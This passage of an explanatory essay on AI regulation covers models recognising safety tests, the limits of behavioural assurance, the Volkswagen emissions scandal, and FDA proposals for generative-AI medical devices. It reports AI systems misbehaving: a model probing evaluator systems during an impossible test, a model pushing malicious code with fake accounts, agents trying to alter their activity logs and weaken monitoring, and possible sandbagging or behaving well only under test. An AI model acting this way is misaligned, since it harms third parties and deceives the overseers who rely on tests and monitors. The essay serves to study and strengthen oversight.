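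Models can also try to pass a test by unintended means. During one hacking evaluation, which AISI staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. AISI reports that this set off a security alert but did no damage. The model may have been trying only to complete the exercise, but its behavior is still worrying because an approval test would reward the same persistence whenever it worked and nobody noticed.

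### How often do models recognise a test?

In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

The 96% figure is easy to misread, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless.

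Anthropic's own figures are closer to what a regulator needs to know. The company examined the model's internal signals during automated audits, and another model judged whether awareness of a test had influenced a real choice. Anthropic reported such an influence in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of how the behaviour changed or by how much. Ignoring an obviously fake email and hiding an attempt at sabotage could both count towards the 43%.

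OpenAI has also acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when it is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic replies from simulated software can give a test away. A model that recognizes a test of dangerous capabilities could deliberately do badly on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of biological and chemical weapons.

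The ability to recognise a test therefore seems to come with general capability, without developers having to add it separately. This weakens the argument that behaving well everywhere is the easiest way to pass.

### What recognition does to the evidence

A capable model should notice when a scenario is implausible, and noticing doesn't reveal its aims. Similarly, a doctor who knows that an inspector is in the room may treat patients exactly as usual. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to say that it suspects a test, but asks it to behave as if the consequences might be real. An aligned model could recognise every test and follow that instruction.

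Recognising a test gives a misaligned model an opportunity to pass it. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 tasks during real use but never when it recognises that it is being tested, which it does in 90% of trials. A test that allows no failures in 3,000 trials would normally give a model this bad only a 5% chance of passing. Here only 300 of the trials can reveal misbehaviour, so the model has about a 74% chance of passing. The regulator would need about 30,000 trials to bring that chance back down to 5%. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the misbehaviour.

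The AISI figure covers only evaluations, but how often a model suspects a test matters less than whether it can tell tests from real use. A model that suspected a test in 96% of evaluations and 96% of ordinary conversations would have little chance to behave differently in the two. If the figure for ordinary conversations were only 5%, its test results could be very misleading.

A model's belief that it is in a test can also make it behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and turned off the model's safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the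 maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

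That advice reasonably treats bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour. A model that attacks people because it has persuaded itself that they are not real could make the same mistake in ordinary use. Good behaviour is less informative because a misaligned model has a reason to fake it.

The incident also led to a dispute over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. Test results alone may not settle this question, and a regulator deciding whether to approve one of those models would face it too.

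### Volkswagen's emissions software

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where cars ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, the car used its full emission controls. On the road, it switched to settings that produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015. The company later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

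Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference in 2014 by fitting cars with portable equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen recalled cars that December for a software change, but California's regulators tested them again and found only limited improvement. The company admitted what it had done after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

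The case supports both sides. All three cars had passed the same official test, but the pass meant little for two of them, and Volkswagen's first repair did not solve the problem. The BMW, though, shows that the requirement did not push every manufacturer into cheating. Regulators' power to withhold approval also eventually forced Volkswagen to explain itself.

Detecting the same behaviour in an AI model would be harder. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the cars to cheat, so investigators could look for the instructions and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. A model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and the threat of a fine would then help only by making the company look harder for the behaviour. The West Virginia researchers also had a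 pollutant to measure and equipment that the cars' software could not detect, but there is no comparable way to measure a model's aims.

### Can behavioural tests support the claims?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators want proof that behavioural tests cannot provide. These tests observe what a model does, and a model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Passing therefore cannot establish that the objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu call assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

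One paper compared the evidence accepted under 21 laws, guidelines and company commitments with what independent evaluators can check. Testing can establish that a model has a capability, or that its error rates for different groups stay within a limit. Singapore's AI Verify came out best because most of its claims can be tested in this way. The mismatch was greatest for claims that a model has no hidden objectives.

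The central point is correct for a model that hides its objective perfectly, since it would pass as often as an aligned one. Tests can still help when the hiding is imperfect. In the first row of the earlier table, a behavioural test reduced the misaligned share from 20% to 2.6%. That is far from proving that a model is aligned, but it could change a regulator's decision. It is hard to know which row applies. Researchers can estimate this by deliberately training misaligned models and measuring how many pass, although a model that became misaligned by accident might hide it better or worse.

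Their account of what the law demands is less convincing. California's SB 53, for example, does not require companies to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu infer that demand from what they think would make the required risk assessments meaningful. They acknowledge that regulators may deliberately ask companies to follow a process instead of proving a result. They also write that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, but the law includes fines. They checked only 4 of the comparison's 21 entries against the original legal text, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a count.

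To strengthen the evidence, they propose a pilot in which developers voluntarily provide three kinds of information about the model's internals. The first comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a particular pattern in the network's signals. The second shows which parts of the network the safe behaviour depends on, and the third shows whether those patterns emerged during safety training. An independent organisation would reproduce the results on secure computers, apply thresholds that the developer could not lower, and publish its findings even if the model failed.

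Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If the 95% detection rate held for whole models, adding a probe to the second row of the table would reduce the misaligned share from 17% to about 1%. This is optimistic because the probes classified responses in staged scenarios, and a model might deceive rarely or in ways absent from the probe's training data.

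Developers could also train a model to pass the probe. Seth and Sankarapu admit that a company might produce a model with the right internal pattern but one that has no effect on the model's behavior in use. They expect three kinds of evidence to be harder to fake than one, which is plausible but untested at this scale. They consider probes feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the complete set of checks not yet feasible for the largest models. Recent findings that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had believed may make such checks easier.

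Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, shares the concern that models' awareness of being tested undermines evaluations, and expects more capable models to conceal that awareness better. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives from behaviour alone, or if internal evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models.

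### Which lessons carry over from medicine, cars and factories?

The lessons carry over well to ordinary mistakes. A language model that misreads patients' records will probably do so in a test too, and a hospital can count the errors. The arithmetic of the taxi example still applies, as does the bias towards systems that are cheap to test. The IDx-DR results are also relevant, because the system missed more disease in clinics than in the laboratory even though it could not detect that it was being tested.

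The statistical part of that experience is a poor guide to deliberate concealment. Insulin calculators do not detect when they are being tested, and cars do so only if someone writes software for it, as Volkswagen did. Crashes and wrong doses can also be counted. A misaligned model might behave well for months and then misuse one important permission, so a long record without incidents would provide weaker assurance than the same record from a driverless taxi. Some misalignment can still be counted, as the 9 bad runs out of 43 show, but the model in those runs did not hide what it was doing.

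Factory safety systems may be the most useful precedent, because their limits work regardless of what the main controller does. A company can similarly keep a model away from passwords, block its internet access, or require a person to approve certain actions. None of these limits depends on the model being aligned, and a developer can test them separately. They would also have prevented much of the trouble in AISI's hacking exercise.

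Unlike a forklift, an AI system may try to disable its own safeguards. 凤凰网 reports that, by OpenAI's account, GPT-6 Astra agents tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. Their reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in tampering with that reasoning. A factory engineer calculates how often a safety controller fails by accident, but an AI developer would also have to show that the controller holds up against a capable model looking for a way around it.

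## Can a requirement be written that does not favour ease of testing?

A regulator has to decide what proof to require, when to require it and who should pay for it, and these decisions affect which products can meet the requirement. The main alternatives to a strict test before release each reduce one bias but tend to introduce another.

| Change to the requirement | What it helps | What it may favour instead |
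|---|---|---|
| Judge results, not design | Systems that work well but are hard to explain | Companies that already have many users |
| Collect evidence after release | Companies that cannot afford a large trial | Products whose failures go unnoticed |
| Agree on updates in advance | Products that change often | Small, predictable updates |
| Test general competence | Systems with too many uses to test one by one | Systems that do well in exams |
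| Share the cost of tests | Small companies and systems that are expensive to test | Systems that suit the shared test |

### Judging results instead of design

A regulator can state how well a system must perform and leave the design to the developer. The UN rules for driverless vehicles partly do this by requiring a car to drive at least as well as a competent human. Such a rule does not penalise a system for being hard to explain, but the developer needs enough data to show how well it works.

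Suppose half of patients with a certain illness recover under ordinary care, and a developer believes its program would raise that to 55%. A randomised trial would need about 3,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A company that already serves 100,000 patients could enrol 3,100 quickly, but a start-up that recruits 50 a month would need more than five years. If the program raised recovery to 60%, about 770 patients would be enough, and the start-up could recruit them in 16 months.

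Established companies therefore gain most from this kind of rule when the improvements are small. A regulator can reduce their advantage by letting newcomers release a product to a limited number of people and collect data from its use.

### Releasing first and measuring later

In December 2025, the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that help treat common chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. A company in the pilot can supply its device to certain Medicare patients without the usual authorisation if it collects data on how they fare and reports the results. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine. A linked Medicare programme ties part of care providers' payment to whether their patients' health improves.

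Limbic, a British company, makes a conversational AI tool that supports people in mental health treatment between sessions. A clinic using a tool like this can give patients a standard depression questionnaire every month and soon find out whether their scores improve. Many people with depression get better anyway, so the clinic would also need a comparison group. The clinic would learn little from the scores about rare failures, such as a conversation in which the tool missed signs that someone was suicidal.

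Suppose a tool of this kind gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, and patients have 50,000 conversations with it a month. If clinicians review a random 1% of them, they have a 45% chance of seeing at least one of the roughly 60 dangerous answers patients receive in the first year. Requiring evidence after release can therefore favour products whose failures nobody notices. Car crashes are harder to miss, so provisional approval with monthly reports, which the Dutch authority gave Tesla, suits cars better.

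Staged approval can limit the harm. The regulator might first allow 30,000 conversations and have clinicians read all of them, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each. If they found no dangerous advice, the regulator could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, and could then allow wider use. A tool that failed at that rate would give about three dangerous answers during the first stage. But confirming a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take ten times as much reading, so developers would soon want software to do the reading.

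### When the later evidence is poor

Removing a product that people already use can take years. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker run another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA guidance has long allowed data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, though, the agency has been reluctant to let those questions wait. One reason may be that a company has to persuade the regulator that its product works before release, but afterwards the regulator often has to justify taking the product away from people who have come to rely on it, while the company earns money it can spend on contesting the decision.

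Regulators can act quickly when a failure is obvious. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways within a week of the November construction incident. Withdrawal should also be easier under TEMPO than it was with Makena, because the FDA has only agreed not to enforce certain rules against participating companies.

A regulator could also make permission expire unless the company presents good results by a fixed date. The company would still have to prove its case, and missing data would count against it. The date would have to allow enough time for results to appear, or the rule would favour products with quick results, which long cancer trials also seem to have done.

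### Agreeing on updates in advance

A rule that requires a new review for every update gives developers a reason to keep selling an old version. A predetermined change control plan reduces this problem. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

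These plans work best for changes that a developer can foresee. A company can easily describe how it would retrain a scan-reading program on more scans, but it may not be able to describe a kind of model that nobody has invented yet. A plan can also keep parts of the design from changing, as UpDoc's does by requiring its dosing logic to remain deterministic.

Many companies build their products on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company supplies and may change without warning. A device maker could repeat its tests every night, as the consultancy Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. Nightly tests would catch a large change quickly but could miss an increase in rare errors. The device maker could instead pay the supplier to keep the old version running, but then patients would not benefit from the supplier's improvements.

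### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, such as programs that hold conversations or draft reports. Companies have usually tested medical software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA thinks generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. The agency emphasises in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that it is not yet proposing a policy, and it leaves open whether the law already allows the approaches it discusses.

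Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid that the FDA might use to assess risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts. At the low end, the software gives information without recommending an action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. Further along, it directs someone to act, for example by telling a patient to go to an emergency department. At the high end, it takes action itself, with or without a clinician's supervision.

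The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. For software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection would rank below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would expect more evidence for riskier devices. This might correct a weakness of the 510(k) route, which let UpDoc reach patients without a clinical trial. The grid would also make relabelling harder. The FDA does not accept that adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice less directive, and it would assess whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions to the patient. But Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid fits the existing Classes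 I to III.

The FDA borrows its approach to testing from the way medicine trains and licenses doctors, who aren't tested on every patient they might meet. Similarly, a developer would test its finished device on benchmarks of general abilities, choosing from ten areas according to the device's use and risk.

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the intended use; admitting uncertainty |
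| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations such as doses; communication |
| Consistency | Giving reliable answers when users repeat or reword a question; working equally well for different groups of patients |
| Independent action | Planning safely, noticing errors in other software, and asking a person before doing something irreversible |

The tests would penalise too much caution as well as too little. A program that sent every patient to an emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would still do harm.

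The developer would then confirm the device's performance in more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Run the device on records of past patients.
2. Run it in a working clinic, but hide its outputs from the people giving care.
3. Have it deal with actors trained to play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge how it handles real cases.
5. Study its effects on new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

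Riskier devices would need more rigorous methods, and some devices would not need a study of new patients. When a question has no single right answer, the developer could compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. Digital Health Insights adds that the FDA might compare the device alone with a clinician using it, depending on the device's intended use. The choice of comparison could decide whether a device passes, because a device that is right 85% of the time would outperform a doctor who is right 80% of the time but would not improve that doctor's accuracy if the doctor ignored it.

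Competency tests should help broad systems, because a developer would not have to prove every use separately. But regulators may learn less from such tests about a machine than about a doctor. A doctor who can answer hard questions about a drug can usually also convert milligrams to grams, whereas Konrad and colleagues stress that AI can do well on one task and badly on a very similar one. A good average score could therefore hide a dangerous gap, just as a pooled test could hide a taxi's weakness in snow.

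The FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the supplier of a foundation model could describe the model's design, training data and known failures in health care, and promise to give notice of updates. Device makers could cite the file with the supplier's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so each device maker would still have to provide evidence for its own product. The file could help small companies that have no access to the supplier's confidential information, but only if the supplier takes part. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

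The agency's most important question may be whether to accept more uncertainty before release if companies monitor their devices closely afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports this approach, arguing that trials before release can bankrupt a company and cover only one version of its product. It has lobbied for the idea since 2024 and sells services to companies that would benefit. The argument is strongest for common errors, which monitoring would reveal quickly, and weaker for rare but severe ones, as the example of dangerous advice showed.

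### The responses

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time the comment period closed on 19 October 2026, or soon after, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in principle but warns that if a small difference in a device's position on the grid led to much heavier requirements, companies might "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". For example, a company might make its program's advice just vague enough to avoid directing patients to act, even if clearer advice would help them more.

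The Chamber also objects to tests of general "competency" and would prefer to test the specific tasks a device must do, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. That would give more reliable evidence about each task, but it would bring back some of the disadvantage for systems that do many things. The FDA's ten areas are a compromise, since they are broader than single tasks but still produce separate results.

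People disagree about who should do the monitoring. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The telehealth group ATA Action also wants manufacturers to be accountable, and it supports change control plans and joint federal and state programmes for trying out new devices (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

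When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices in use, the manufacturers' group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", MedTech Dive reported. Hospitals urged the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' shortage of resources, according to 24x7. If the FDA relaxed its pre-release tests and then gave in to these objections, it would have less evidence both before and after release.

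A decision could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency may set policy case by case, as it did with the first change control plans.

### Who writes the test, and who pays?

A shared test can make proof much cheaper. If a test for medical conversation software cost $20 million to develop, few start-ups could afford their own. If 40 developers split the cost of one test, each would pay $500,000, or a government could pay for all of it. Governments can also fund tests that customers are unlikely to pay for, such as the simulated company network on which the UK AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability.

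Public funding for testing would not always be enough. In the driverless taxi example, the all-weather car would not have been the better investment under the zero-failure rule even if testing had been free. Public funding therefore works best with a pass mark that allows for some chance failures.

Developers may also train their models on a public test, deliberately or by accident. A model that answers 80% of new questions correctly would score 84% on a 1,000-question test if 200 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but developers who know nothing about the test may waste time preparing the wrong evidence, as makers of new medical devices seem to have done. Konrad and colleagues recommend publishing the scoring rules and the kinds of failure being tested, while keeping sensitive tests private. Medical licensing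 exams work in much the same way.

The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could run benchmark tests, look after the data and judge the answers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A tester that depends on developers for income may judge them leniently, so it matters who chooses the tester as well as who pays. The FDA would also allow a language model to judge answers if it met the same standard of independence. Innolitics suggests that people could mark 1,000 reports and use the results to train a model to mark thousands more. This would make large tests affordable, but a model might give higher marks to answers that resemble its own, which would help products built on similar models.

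If every company prepares for the same test, they may all neglect the same problem. Regulators can reduce this risk by changing the questions regularly and checking the results against what happens to patients.

### Permission for a use, not a model

Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model can provide useful evidence. What they call the "open-box fallacy" is the stronger claim that nobody should use a model for serious decisions until people can explain how it works inside. Even a full explanation would not tell a regulator whether anyone was monitoring the results or could stop the system if it caused harm. They would instead authorise each use separately, and only if it met six conditions:

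1. People actually use the system within the approved limits.
2. Someone can check its outputs.
3. Someone monitors it for failures after release.
4. A named person or organisation is responsible for it.
5. People affected by its decisions can get reasons and appeal.
6. The organisation has decided in advance what would lead it to restrict or withdraw the system.

Strength in one area could not make up for a failure in another. A hospital program with no monitoring plan would not get permission, however accurate or readable it was. Medicine scores poorly on monitoring in Konrad and colleagues' own comparison, so many AI devices already in hospitals would probably fail this standard.

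The proposal would remove the advantage that some rules give to legible systems, but it would still favour systems whose outputs people can check, as Konrad and colleagues openly accept. Where nobody can check the outputs, they would let AI assist a named person but not make important decisions alone.

The most serious objection is that tests and monitoring may miss hidden objectives that inspecting the model's internals might reveal. Konrad and colleagues agree that internal evidence is probably the most direct signal of such objectives, but reply that understanding a problem does not mean being able to fix it. They cite a clinical experiment in which researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal signals much better than the model's outputs dealt with them, a gap of 53 percentage points.

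That reply does not fully meet the objection. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model does not need to know how to repair it, and could refuse permission if an inspection reliably detected a hidden objective. The experiment suggests that internal signals can reveal things that outputs do not, although recognising a medical hazard is much easier than recognising a hidden objective.

The argument for judging a limited use is strongest when the limits actually restrict what the system can do. A program that can only grade photographs of the retina has little opportunity to pursue a hidden objective, and doctors can check its results. An AI agent that writes software and has access to a company's passwords has far more opportunity, even if its permit covers only one job. Konrad and colleagues accept that internal evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal, so for such agents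 their position is close to that of the people they criticise. But nobody yet has an inspection method reliable enough to require.
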